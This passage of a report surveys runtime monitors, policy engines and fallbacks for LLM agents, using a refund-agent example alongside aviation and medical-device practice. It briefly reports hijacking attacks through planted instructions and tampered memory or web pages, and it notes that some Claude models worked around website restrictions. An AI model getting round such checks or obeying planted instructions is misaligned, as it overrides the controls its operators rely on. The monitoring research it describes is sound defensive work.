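Kamath and colleagues measured harm separately, by listing the malicious calls for each adversarial task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five of the 17 retail attacks on its own and none with Agent-C. Even if real fraudsters behave like the simulated ones, no successes in 34 attacks means the true success rate could still be as high as about 8%.

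Task success rose slightly, from 71.8% to 75.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% with GPT-5, partly because the measure counts a task only if the agent also followed the rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking forbidden changes with simple checks can also help agents complete tasks when the tools would otherwise make those changes without raising an error, because an early wrong change to the database can make a task impossible to finish.

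Agent-C's main drawback is that it slows agents down. With Qwen3-32B, a model that developers can run themselves, it increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds. In a test on retail tasks with a smaller Qwen3 model, prompting again from the start made the model generate about two-thirds more text than going back to the rejected choice did.

Kamath and colleagues also tested AgentSpec on customer-service tasks, using agents built on Qwen3 models. The agents broke no rule in 82.27% of tasks with AgentSpec, compared with 37.79% with no monitor. The 90% reported in AgentSpec's own paper is the share of risky programs that the rules caught, so it is not directly comparable with the 82.27%.

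Kamath and colleagues also wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison, and those rules failed to enforce the airline's restrictions on cancelling flights. AgentSpec's conditions are ordinary code that can read the whole trace, so its own developers might have written rules that narrowed the gap.

### ContrAgent: contracts over a whole session

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) replaces the solver with automata like the one that tracked order 4821 in the previous section. Its system, ContrAgent, uses one automaton for each contract's assumption and another for its guarantee, so it can report whether the agent or its environment failed.

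In one ContrAgent example, a contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent removes the call from the trace before the call runs. Depending on the contract, it then blocks the call, substitutes a safe alternative or passes the case to a person. It also sends the agent a message about the problem, for example that it must check the policy first. For a duty such as confirming every refund, ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if a refund remains unconfirmed.

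Xiao and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, on 40 tasks in each of seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The policy permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the policy | 91% | 32% | none |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
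| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The second language model blocked forbidden tasks as well as ContrAgent did, but it also blocked three-quarters of the permitted tasks. Putting the policy in the prompt became less effective as policies grew. Where ten or more rules applied, the prompted agent completed 18% of permitted tasks, while the agent under ContrAgent completed all of them.

In a larger test, Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had done something forbidden, and the contracts caught only about 75% of them. The monitor missed the rest mainly because the contracts didn't cover those violations; it misread hardly any events. ContrAgent rarely blocked acceptable runs, with a false-alarm rate below 1% for 19 of the 23 models in the recordings.

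The contracts also did well on R-Judge, the collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe. ContrAgent caught 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. However, Xiao and colleagues had based the contracts on R-Judge's own list of risks.

Another of their tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to hijack an agent. ContrAgent cut successful attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1% and hardly reduced the agent's useful work. It treated a payee or an email address as suspicious if it came from a tool result, unless the user had named it or the task called for it. Its list of what each task called for came partly from the benchmark's reference answers, which a retailer would not have.

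Xiao and colleagues also used ContrAgent to grade recorded customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench. The share of tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed in all four attempts without breaking a rule was 0% in each of the three areas tested. Nearly all its successful conversations broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. When that rule was excluded, the shares were 59%, 26% and 19%. A single conformance percentage can therefore make a breach of etiquette look as serious as a fraudulent refund, so a standard should require separate results for each rule.

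### ShieldAgent: weighing rules from policy documents

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes a system for enforcing rules on agents that use websites. GPT-4o extracts individual requirements from policy documents and writes them as rules in temporal logic, then splits vague rules and merges duplicates. Training on labelled examples gives each rule a weight. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and establishes the facts they need by searching the history or asking a model yes-or-no questions. Conventional software then checks the rules.

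ShieldAgent can allow an action that breaks a rule. It compares taking the action with not taking it, and scores each option as e raised to the total weight of the rules that option satisfies. Suppose an agent is about to pay a late refund. Paying breaks a rule of weight 1 against late refunds, while refusing breaks a rule of weight 2 that the retailer must honour refunds it has promised. Paying scores e² and refusing scores e¹, so ShieldAgent gives paying a probability of e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%, and refusing 27%. It allows the payment if the difference between these probabilities clears a threshold the developer sets.

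This is a reasonable way to handle conflicting rules and rules that GPT-4o extracted badly. But a retailer using it can't promise an insurer that its agent never pays late refunds.

Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on recorded runs in six web environments. It judged 90.4% of cases correctly when attackers had tampered with the agent's memory or reference material, and 91.7% when they had tampered with web pages. GuardAgent, an earlier system in which one language model checks another, scored 81.4% and 84.8%. ShieldAgent wrongly flagged 4% to 5.6% of safe runs, while GuardAgent wrongly flagged 10.7% to 14.3%. However, ShieldAgent took over 30 seconds per case.

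Results were weaker when ShieldAgent checked a live agent step by step and gave it feedback. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the share of completed tasks that followed the policies rose from 22.8% to 50.7%.

### Acting on predicted risk

The monitors described so far mostly respond when the agent proposes a forbidden action, which is too late for some rules. Blocking actions can't make an agent pay a refund within seven days, but a monitor that predicts a missed deadline could alert someone in time.

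*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, originally called Pro2Guard. Developers choose a few yes-or-no questions that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in past runs and converts the counts into probabilities. It adds one to the count of every possible move so that moves that never appeared in those runs don't get a probability of zero. A model checker then calculates the chance that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this chance falls below a threshold, ProbGuard intervenes.

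To apply this calculation to the refund deadline, suppose an unpaid refund has a 40% chance of being paid each day. At the start of day three, five days remain, so the chance of missing the deadline is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the refund is still unpaid at the start of day four, the chance rises to 0.6⁴, or about 13%. A monitor that requires a 90% chance of meeting the deadline would raise the alarm then, with four days left to fix the problem.

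In household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% when it added a warning to the model's prompt, but the agent completed about a fifth fewer tasks than it did without ProbGuard. The model could ignore the warning, which may explain why so much unsafe behaviour remained. Halting the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed even fewer tasks.

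Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a driving system with no language model. ProbGuard predicted every violation in seven scenarios, but at the loosest threshold the warning time ranged from 15.84 seconds down to 0.01 seconds, which is too short to be useful. With enough recorded runs, ProbGuard can guarantee that its estimate is probably close to the true risk. The driving models used only 30 runs per scenario, far fewer than that guarantee requires. A refund agent poses a further problem, because fraudsters may behave unlike anyone in the records.

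ProbGuard learns its model before release, whereas AgentGuard keeps updating its model while the agent runs. Koohestani (2025) applied AgentGuard to an agent that repairs software. AgentGuard records each move, such as from collecting information to trying a fix, and estimates the chance of success and the number of steps still needed. A high step estimate may mean that the agent is repeating itself without making progress, and a developer can set AgentGuard to raise an alert or respond automatically. Koohestani shows that AgentGuard can be built but doesn't report how well it predicts failures.

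Agent Behavioral Contracts, a 2026 proposal by V. P. Bhardwaj, sets limits on an agent's behaviour over a session. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues explain in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) that such a contract must hold with at least a stated probability and confidence over a set number of steps. For example, a retailer might need to be 95% confident that its agent obeys the contract in at least 99% of 20-step stretches. Showing this would take about 300 stretches without a violation, provided the stretches were independent, which those from one conversation usually aren't.

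The proposal also includes a theorem that limits how far behaviour can drift from the contract. In tests, the contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 "soft" violations per session that agents without contracts missed. An agent without a contract has nothing to check itself against, so this comparison doesn't show whether the contracts prevented any harm.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single checkpoint can make an agent safe, because the necessary facts become available at different times. A plan's compliance with policy can be checked before the agent looks at the world. Whether the current conditions are ones the agent was approved for depends on fresh observations, and whether a robot is moving safely can only be judged as it moves. They propose a separate monitor for each stage. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all of them hold is at least

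p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 1 − 1

so three monitors at 99% each guarantee at least 97% overall, even if their failures are related. A refund agent has no moving parts and may not need the third monitor. The second would still be useful, for example to stop refunds when the order database is out of date.

### Newer models and outside tests

Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 with much stronger models. None of the measured results for Agent-C, ShieldAgent, ProbGuard or ContrAgent comes from a model released in 2026.

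A fixed rule should block the same call whichever model proposes it. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker Gemini model, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, while the share blocked by the prompted agent fell from 94% to 45%. A stronger model, however, may find a route that the monitor doesn't cover. Some Claude models did this in 2026 when they worked around restrictions on real websites. The customer-service benchmarks offer few such routes because they give an agent only a short list of tools.

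A stronger model may also break fewer rules, leaving the monitor less to prevent. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested checks on tool calls in τ²-Bench and found no significant effect. A retailer therefore can't assume that adding a monitor will improve its agent, though this finding doesn't contradict the Agent-C results, which came from different checks.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* also observes that researchers usually propose an enforcement system together with their own benchmark. Chen and colleagues did this with ShieldAgent, though they also tested it on three existing benchmarks. ContrAgent grew out of open-source software from Sponsio Labs, where two of its three authors work. However scrupulous they were, the designers knew what their systems were good at when they chose the tests and wrote the rules. The evidence would be more convincing if one team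 wrote rules from a policy and a second team, which the first had never met, tried to get past them.

### Cedar, a policy engine in commercial use

Most of these systems are research prototypes, but commercial services such as Amazon Verified Permissions already use Cedar to make access decisions. AWS also uses it to check agents' tool calls in Bedrock AgentCore. Joseph Cutler and colleagues described the language and its proofs in a 2024 paper, *Cedar*.

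Each request to Cedar states who wants to do what to which resource, along with any other relevant facts. A retailer could write two policies for refunds:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refunds",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when { context.amount <= 100 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) unless { context.item_received };
```

The first allows the agent to issue refunds of up to $100. The second forbids any refund for an item that hasn't arrived. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. Cedar therefore refuses any action the retailer forgets to cover.

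Cutler and colleagues wrote a mathematical model of Cedar in the proof-checking language Lean and proved that it always follows these two principles. Cedar also has a validator that checks policies before use. The team proved that if the validator accepts a policy and requests arrive in the declared format, the policy can't fail because a fact is missing or of the wrong type.

Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation. If a request left out whether the item had arrived, the "forbid" policy above would cause an error, and Cedar would allow an $80 refund based on the first policy alone. Validating both the policies and the requests prevents this.

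The proofs are about the Lean model, but Amazon's services run a separate program written in Rust. Cedar's developers compare the two on millions of randomly generated requests. This testing is strong evidence that they agree, but it does not prove it.

The proofs also don't establish whether the retailer chose the right policies, or whether the program that reports an item's arrival is correct. Cedar doesn't keep a record of earlier requests. *Tether* (2026) proposes a policy engine that does, and compares policies for an agent that uploads a report. The Cedar version lists the file that the agent may upload. A version in Dogwood, a language that can refer to past events, forbids uploading any file that the agent copied from any server on a list and hasn't rewritten since.

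Even the Dogwood policy works well only if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files. If the agent has a general command line instead, each event is a string of text, and the policy can only approximate the rule. A retailer that wants to enforce precise rules should therefore give its agent narrow tools, such as one that only issues refunds.

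## Falling back to a safe state

When a policy engine such as Cedar blocks an agent's tool call, the customer is still waiting and the task may be half finished. Blocking is enough only if it is safe to do nothing. An aircraft in flight needs continuous control, so aviation engineers pair the runtime monitor with a trusted backup that can take over.

### A trusted backup for an untrusted part

Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known by its number, F3269-21, describes it mainly for drones. (ASTM is an international standards body.) It lets a designer use a part that nobody developed to the usual aviation standards, such as a neural network or a component made for cars. ASTM calls this part the complex function and surrounds it with four others:

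- The input manager checks incoming data, for example by comparing several sensors.
- The safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft or both, and chooses which function is in control.
- The switch passes on the output of the chosen function, and only that one.
- The recovery function produces a dependable output that keeps the aircraft safe.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of the group that revised the standard, write in *ASTM F3269* that all four parts around the complex function must meet the assurance level that function would have needed by itself. For example, if a failure of the neural network could destroy the aircraft, all four parts need level A. The recovery function may fly the aircraft less well than the network, but it has to be safe wherever the network operates.

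The designer also sets an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an inner limit at which the monitor switches to the recovery function. The gap between them must leave enough time to notice the problem, choose and start a recovery function, switch to it and complete the recovery.

Suppose an aircraft is descending towards flat ground at 100 m/s. The monitor and switch take half a second, and the recovery function then accelerates the aircraft upwards at a steady 40 m/s². The height it needs is

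100 × 0.5 + 100² / (2 × 40) = 50 + 125 = 175 m

so the monitor must switch at 175 m or higher. If the monitor and switch take a second longer, the figure rises to 275 m. A much higher threshold would be safer, but it would keep interrupting a pilot who is flying low on purpose. ASTM therefore tells designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

Designers must also identify the conditions in which a monitor would detect trouble and those in which a recovery function would work. They may use the system only where the two sets of conditions overlap.

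The idea predates the standard, as Seto and colleagues described it in 1998 as the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha applied it to aircraft in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". *ADMITBench* (2026) mentions a later version, Black-Box Simplex, for controllers whose inner workings nobody can inspect. A retailer that rents its language model generally can't inspect the model's inner workings either.

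### Ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used this kind of system on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, pulls the aircraft away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot. ASTM uses it as a worked example in which the untrusted complex function is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

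The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that one pilot the system saved, from an allied country, lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and the aircraft rolled itself upright.

Air Combat Command, the Air Force branch that operates many of these fighters, says testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure before the system entered service. By the 3/n rule, that supports a failure rate of at most about 0.18%, if the tests resembled real emergencies. That limit is far higher than one in a billion, but the system only has to act when the pilot is already about to crash, so even an imperfect backup saves lives. A needless recovery at the wrong moment could still be dangerous, and the number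 of pilots saved doesn't measure how often that happens.

### Cars and insulin pumps

An automated car's usual fallback is to stop. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. Under UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, the car first asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car ordinarily waits at least ten seconds, then turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s².

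The word "minimal" fits because a car stopped on a motorway can still be hit. The fallback can also be wrong for the situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision, but the software had misclassified this one.

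Stopping delivery would be a poor fallback for an automated insulin system, because someone with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin. These systems adjust the dose using a glucose sensor, and many revert to a rate preset for that patient if the sensor signal is lost. The FDA's regulation on pumps that take commands from a separate controller, 21 CFR 880.5730, requires makers to keep treatment safe when the connection fails and when it returns.

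Insulin keeps working for hours after the pump delivers it. If the controller has just given far too much, switching to the preset rate is too late to prevent the overdose and adds a little more insulin. The designer therefore has to limit the automatic doses beforehand, just as the collision-avoidance system has to act while the aircraft still has enough height to recover.

### What an agent can fall back to

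The obvious fallback for the retailer's agent is to stop making changes and pass the customer to a clerk. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) proposes restricting a misbehaving agent to reading or searching, so that it can still answer simple questions. This restriction would prevent a bad refund, but the agent could still reveal any address it can read.

The clerk also has to be available. ASTM requires a recovery function to be ready when the monitor selects it. If the retailer's model supplier has an outage on a busy Saturday, 500 conversations may reach ten clerks at once. Most of those customers can wait, but the retailer needs a way to identify the few who need help immediately.

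The switch to a safe state needs testing too. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six popular frameworks for building agents and found that none reliably prevented further effects after someone paused or cancelled a run.

What the fallback can achieve depends on the action:

| Kind of action | Refund agent | Agent changing a live database | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changes a delivery address before dispatch | Corrects one value | Restore the old value, if nobody has changed it since |
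| Delayable | Requests a refund that waits a day | Marks old records for deletion next month | Keep waiting until a person decides |
| Stageable | Drafts 5,000 emails | Restructures a copy of a table | Discard the draft or copy |
| Irreversible | Reveals an address or sends an instant transfer | Sends customer data to another company | None that restores the old situation, so check beforehand |

Fewer actions are reversible than it seems. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully undoing an action. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. For example, a change to a delivery address meets these conditions until the warehouse acts on it by printing the label.

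Waghmare and Sufi graded 536 real agent tools from R0, which includes tools that only read, to R4, which includes any tool that deliberately sends content to outsiders. They graded 203 tools above R0, and 115 of those were R4. These grades are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. Most of the others were stricter than the draft. A standard that relied on such grades would need to specify whether, for example, an automatic notification to a colleague counts as disclosure.

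Delaying or staging actions is often better because the fallback can then act before anything takes effect. Some recovery systems for agents keep outgoing actions in an outbox until a check approves them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that none of the systems it reviews removes the need to deal with effects already released. Deadlines can also limit how long an action can be delayed. For example, a retailer that must pay refunds within seven days cannot hold one for longer.

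Sometimes an agent can make up for an action without undoing it, for example by charging a customer for the extra amount after paying her twice. *POLAR* (2026) traces agents' use of such compensating actions to a 1987 database technique called the saga, which splits a long task into steps and gives each step a compensating action. If the task fails, the software runs these actions in reverse order. Compensation can also fail, for example if the customer has already spent the money or closed the account. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that the ability to reverse mistakes was the rarest capability, and that the ability to reverse outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

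### When stopping halfway causes harm

Suppose a monitor stops an agent halfway through moving two million customer addresses to a new table while the shop is open. The website now reads from the new table, which has no address for a million customers, while the warehouse still uses the old one. Finishing the move might be safer than stopping. Restoring last night's backup would fix the addresses but erase today's orders.

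Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated a small version of this problem. An agent created a database table, somebody else added a row to it, and the researchers then undid the agent's action. This returned the database to exactly its earlier state but deleted the other person's row. In similar tests with text files, restoring a saved copy erased later edits. Merging the versions preserved edits to separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits.

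Databases partly solve this problem with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the agent fails partway, the database discards the whole group. This works well for small changes, but a single transaction covering two million addresses could block customers' orders for minutes. An engineer would probably fill the new table while everything continued to use the old one, copy across any changes made in the meantime, and switch over at the end. Until the switch, the agent can stop at any point without affecting customers, which gives the fallback the safe state it needs.

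The refund agent has smaller versions of the same problem. A customer wants to exchange a dress for a larger size, and the agent cancels her order before placing the new one. If the monitor stops it between the two steps, she has no dress, and somebody else may buy the last one in the larger size. The agent should reserve the larger dress first, so that the worst result of an interruption is a reservation that somebody has to cancel.

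Turning off the cooling before a chemical reaction has finished can cause an explosion, so chemical engineers have long shut plants down in a set order. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, shows that AI law is less specific. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar means of coming "to a halt in a safe state", but does not define a safe state. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy documents on AI and found that seven had binding requirements on stopping. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may start again.

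A standard for agents could fill part of this gap by requiring developers to list the points where each task can safely stop and to test interrupting it between each step and the next. It should also specify who cleans up after an interruption. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives that job to whoever controls the environment the agent runs in, which may be the retailer, the platform provider or both.

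### Safe states without equations

Ground-collision avoidance works because engineers know which states are safe (the safe set) and how the aircraft moves between them (the dynamics). They can calculate whether a pull-up from a given height and speed will clear the hill ahead, then check the answer in flight.

Many digital tasks have neither a known safe state nor an equation for predicting harm. Whether a partly migrated address table is safe depends on which other programs are reading it, and the agent's developer may not know about all of them. No equation predicts how soon a customer will act on a wrong answer, or whether a thief will copy an address before the agent deletes the message, so nobody can calculate how early the monitor has to act.

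Unlike an aircraft in flight, software can often wait. A refund request can be held at the switch for an hour while a clerk checks it. If an action can be delayed or staged, the designer hardly needs to model the dynamics, because the fallback acts before anything has changed. The analogy with aviation is therefore quite good for a refund agent whose payments all wait a day. It is weak for misleading advice, because no monitor reliably detects such advice and no fallback can undo its effect once the customer has read it. Under ASTM's rule on coverage, a designer would have to keep the agent out of such situations, for example by having clerks answer questions about legal rights.

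### The three-layer proposal

Bensalem and colleagues extend this approach to language-model agents by giving each of three layers its own monitor, fallback and contract. Their example is a care-home robot that must visit three residents before 15:00, bring water if needed and leave people alone during rest periods.

The first layer, the user layer, has the caregiver's instruction and permissions and the home's policies, but no information yet about conditions in the building. Assuming that the request comes from an authorised person, the layer guarantees that the plan complies with those policies and includes only permitted rooms. If the plan does not meet these requirements, the layer rejects it or requests clarification.

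The operational layer observes current conditions and compares them with those in which the robot is certified to work. It guarantees that the robot acts only within those conditions, and can restrict it further by removing tools or requiring more frequent checks. In the example, the layer cancels a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way and lowers the speed limit because a corridor is dim. If conditions become unacceptable, it brings the robot to a minimal risk condition.

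The functional layer monitors the robot's movements in real time. It guarantees that the robot does not hit anyone or push too hard, and it stops the robot when a resident steps into its path. If rearranged furniture blocks the way, the problem goes back to the earlier layers, which revise the plan.

Each layer's guarantee is the assumption that the next layer needs. For example, the functional layer can rely on the speed limit because the operational layer has already set it.

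Suppose the three guarantees hold in 99%, 98% and 97% of tasks. The layers then fail in 1%, 2% and 3% of tasks. At worst these failures never overlap, so at least one layer fails in 6% of tasks, and all three guarantees hold in at least

0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 − 2 = 0.94

of tasks. If the layers failed independently, the result would be 94.1%, and if their failures overlapped as much as possible it would be 97%.

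The bound assumes that the three figures are correct for the tasks the robot will face, and that the three guarantees together cover everything that "safe" should mean. By the 3/n rule, supporting the three figures would take about 300, 150 and 100 independent trials without a failure. This would give 95% confidence in each figure, but the confidence that all three are right could be as low as 85%. A 6% failure rate would also be far too high for a care robot. Guaranteeing at most one failure in a million tasks this way would require each layer to fail no more than about once in three million.

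Bensalem and colleagues give another formula that adds back the chance of each pair of layers failing together. In their example it gives 83.0%, but the exact figure they calculate from the same numbers is 82.6%. The formula is therefore not a valid lower bound, and a standard should not use it.

They describe three open problems. The first is that the steps of an agent's run depend on one another, so ordinary statistics cannot supply the layers' figures, and if several layers use the same language model, one weakness can defeat them all. The second is that conditions drift after release. The third is that an ordinary contract guarantees nothing once its assumption is false. They would prefer a guarantee that weakens gradually, which is feasible for speed or distance, but nobody has a good measure of how much two instructions differ in meaning.

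The third problem is that, in a team of agents, one agent can mislead another without giving it any forbidden instruction. The user layer checks only the human's request. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a verified person.

### When several agents share a task

A team can also behave worse than its members would alone, even if none is trying to mislead the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so the program showed which one they had favoured.

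Teams running Claude Mythos Preview built programs that detected a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A retailer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from tests of the same team on a different task.

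Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. These are the average improvements in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team:

| Change to the team | Improvement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Safety specification written by the manager | 15.2 |
| One programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program | 26.4 |
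| Both the specification and the responsible programmer | 31.8 |

The specification alone helped some models more than others. Combining it with a safety lead was the most reliable remedy, while group chat and peer review among agents did not reliably help.

The agents' records suggest that the gap between teams and single agents arose partly from how teams divided the work. Programmers in ordinary teams mostly kept to their own parts, so teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did. Teams also noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it when they did. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but much less in the news task. The specification did not make teams test more often, and probably just made each programmer more cautious. The safety lead could fix problems in anyone's part because it had permission to change any file.

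The study used only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice as the right one. Even so, it suggests that a standard for teams of agents should require both a written specification and someone responsible for the whole system, with the authority to correct or stop it.

Stopping a team of agents is also harder than stopping one. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points out that overseers must track every piece of work that one agent has passed to another. Otherwise the retailer may halt the refund agent while a second agent that already has its request sends the money. Undoing a team's work is difficult too, because reversing one agent's action may disturb what another has since built on it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this kind of compensation among several active agents as an open problem.

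## Keeping an approval valid after changes

An assessor approves one configuration of the refund agent, but almost every part of it soon changes. In a single quarter, the supplier might release a new version of the language model, marketing staff might add a paragraph about Christmas returns to the prompt, and a developer might add a store credit option to the refund tool. Someone might also rewrite the help pages that the agent retrieves to answer questions, the compliance team might edit a rule, and the monitor might get a security patch.

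The retailer may not notice some of these changes. A rented model often has a name that always points to the supplier's newest version, so the model can change without any change to the retailer's settings. The FAA expects software loaded into an aircraft to have a part number that someone can verify after installation. The retailer can get something similar by asking for a dated version that the supplier won't alter, and by logging which version handled each conversation. But suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, so the retailer doesn't control when the approval ends.

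### Requalifying a tool in aviation

RTCA's DO-330 covers the tools that developers use to build and check aircraft software. According to Rapita Systems, a company that sells such tools, a tool needs qualification if developers use it to meet a DO-178C objective and nobody verifies its output.

Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, describes what happens when a developer wants to reuse a qualified tool:

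1. If the tool's version, its requirements and its working environment are all the same, and the new project doesn't need a higher level of qualification, the developer can reuse it as it is.
2. If only the environment has changed, for example because of a new workstation, the user analyses the effect. It may be enough to show that the environment used for testing still represents the real one, and to review the user's own checks of the tool. The tool's maker doesn't have to take part.
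3. If the tool itself has changed, the analysis must identify which checks to repeat.

After each change, the applicant has to argue that the qualification still holds. Zietsman reads this as a rule that the qualification lapses unless the applicant shows that it is still valid. Pothon's account is milder, but under both accounts an applicant who does no analysis has no valid qualification.

When the supplier replaces the refund agent's model, this scheme requires different checks for different parts of the system. The model is part of the environment for the wrapper that checks refund calls, so the retailer must show that the wrapper still handles the new model's calls correctly. The new model might, for example, make several tool calls at once where the old one made one at a time, which could expose the double-payment flaw described earlier if nobody had considered simultaneous calls. If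 the retailer grades its test conversations with a checker built on the same model, the checker itself has changed, and the retailer must measure the checker's error rate again.

### Approving changes in advance

Device makers can get some changes approved before they make them. In a predetermined change control plan, a maker describes future changes to an AI-enabled device, and the FDA reviews the plan with the device. The maker then doesn't need a new marketing application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The current version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* dates from August 2025.

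The plan must describe the planned changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The FDA's December 2024 edition of the same guidance recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test whose acceptance criteria the maker fixes in advance. A maker that departs from its plan will probably need a new application, and selling the device without one would generally be illegal.

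That edition includes an invented example of intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model so that it gives fewer false alarms while detecting almost as many real emergencies as before. If the retrained model passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it. In another version, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. To add this to the device's stated use, the maker would need a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The FDA would also require a new application in a separate example about ventilator settings, where the plan included the change but the maker had to measure the results against a different reference standard from the one agreed.

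A plan for the refund agent might allow the retailer to move to a later model from the same supplier, with the same tools, permissions and policy. Suppose the old model gave misleading answers in 200 of 10,000 test conversations, and the plan allows the new model's rate to be at most 0.5 percentage points higher. The new model gives misleading answers in 210 of 10,000 conversations. If the conversations are independent, the retailer can be 95% confident that the new model's rate is no more than 0.43 points higher, so it passes. With 1,000 conversations per model and the same error rates, the upper limit would be 1.14 points, and the new model would fail because the test was too small to show that it met the plan's limit.

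The retailer should also compare each new model with the original one. If it compares each model only with the one before it, four replacements could each be half a percentage point worse, and the rate of misleading answers could double from 2% to 4% without anyone breaking the plan. In the FDA's alarm example, the maker prevents this by comparing the retrained model with the original device. The retailer should keep the original model's test results because the supplier may withdraw that model.

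The retailer's main difficulty is describing the change. It knows little more than the new model's name and what the supplier announced, whereas a device maker that retrains its own model knows what data it added. In another of the FDA's examples, the plan lets the maker of software that analyses skin lesions add support for any smartphone whose camera meets a minimum specification. A retailer could likewise define an acceptable model by the tests it has to pass. This would only partly solve the problem, because a camera's resolution is a fairly good guide to its next photograph, and test results are a weaker guide to a model's next conversation, especially with a fraudster.

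If a new model can do more, the retailer may also want to give the agent new tasks, such as approving refunds based on photographs of damaged goods, which the original assessor never considered. For medical software, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published principles in August 2026 that limit changes under these plans to those within the software's original intended use (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). The forum also warned that plans make the first review more complex for both makers and regulators. A retailer that changes models every few months would probably accept the extra complexity, but one that expects to change once might not.

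### Approving the update process

Car makers can send new software to vehicles that people already own. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021 in countries that apply it, deals with this by approving the maker's process for updates as well as the vehicle:

1. An authority audits how the maker manages updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.
2. Before each update, the maker checks which vehicles it suits, which other systems it could disturb, and whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval.
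3. If it affects nothing covered, the maker records its reasons and releases the update. Otherwise, the maker asks the authority whether the vehicle needs an extended or new approval.
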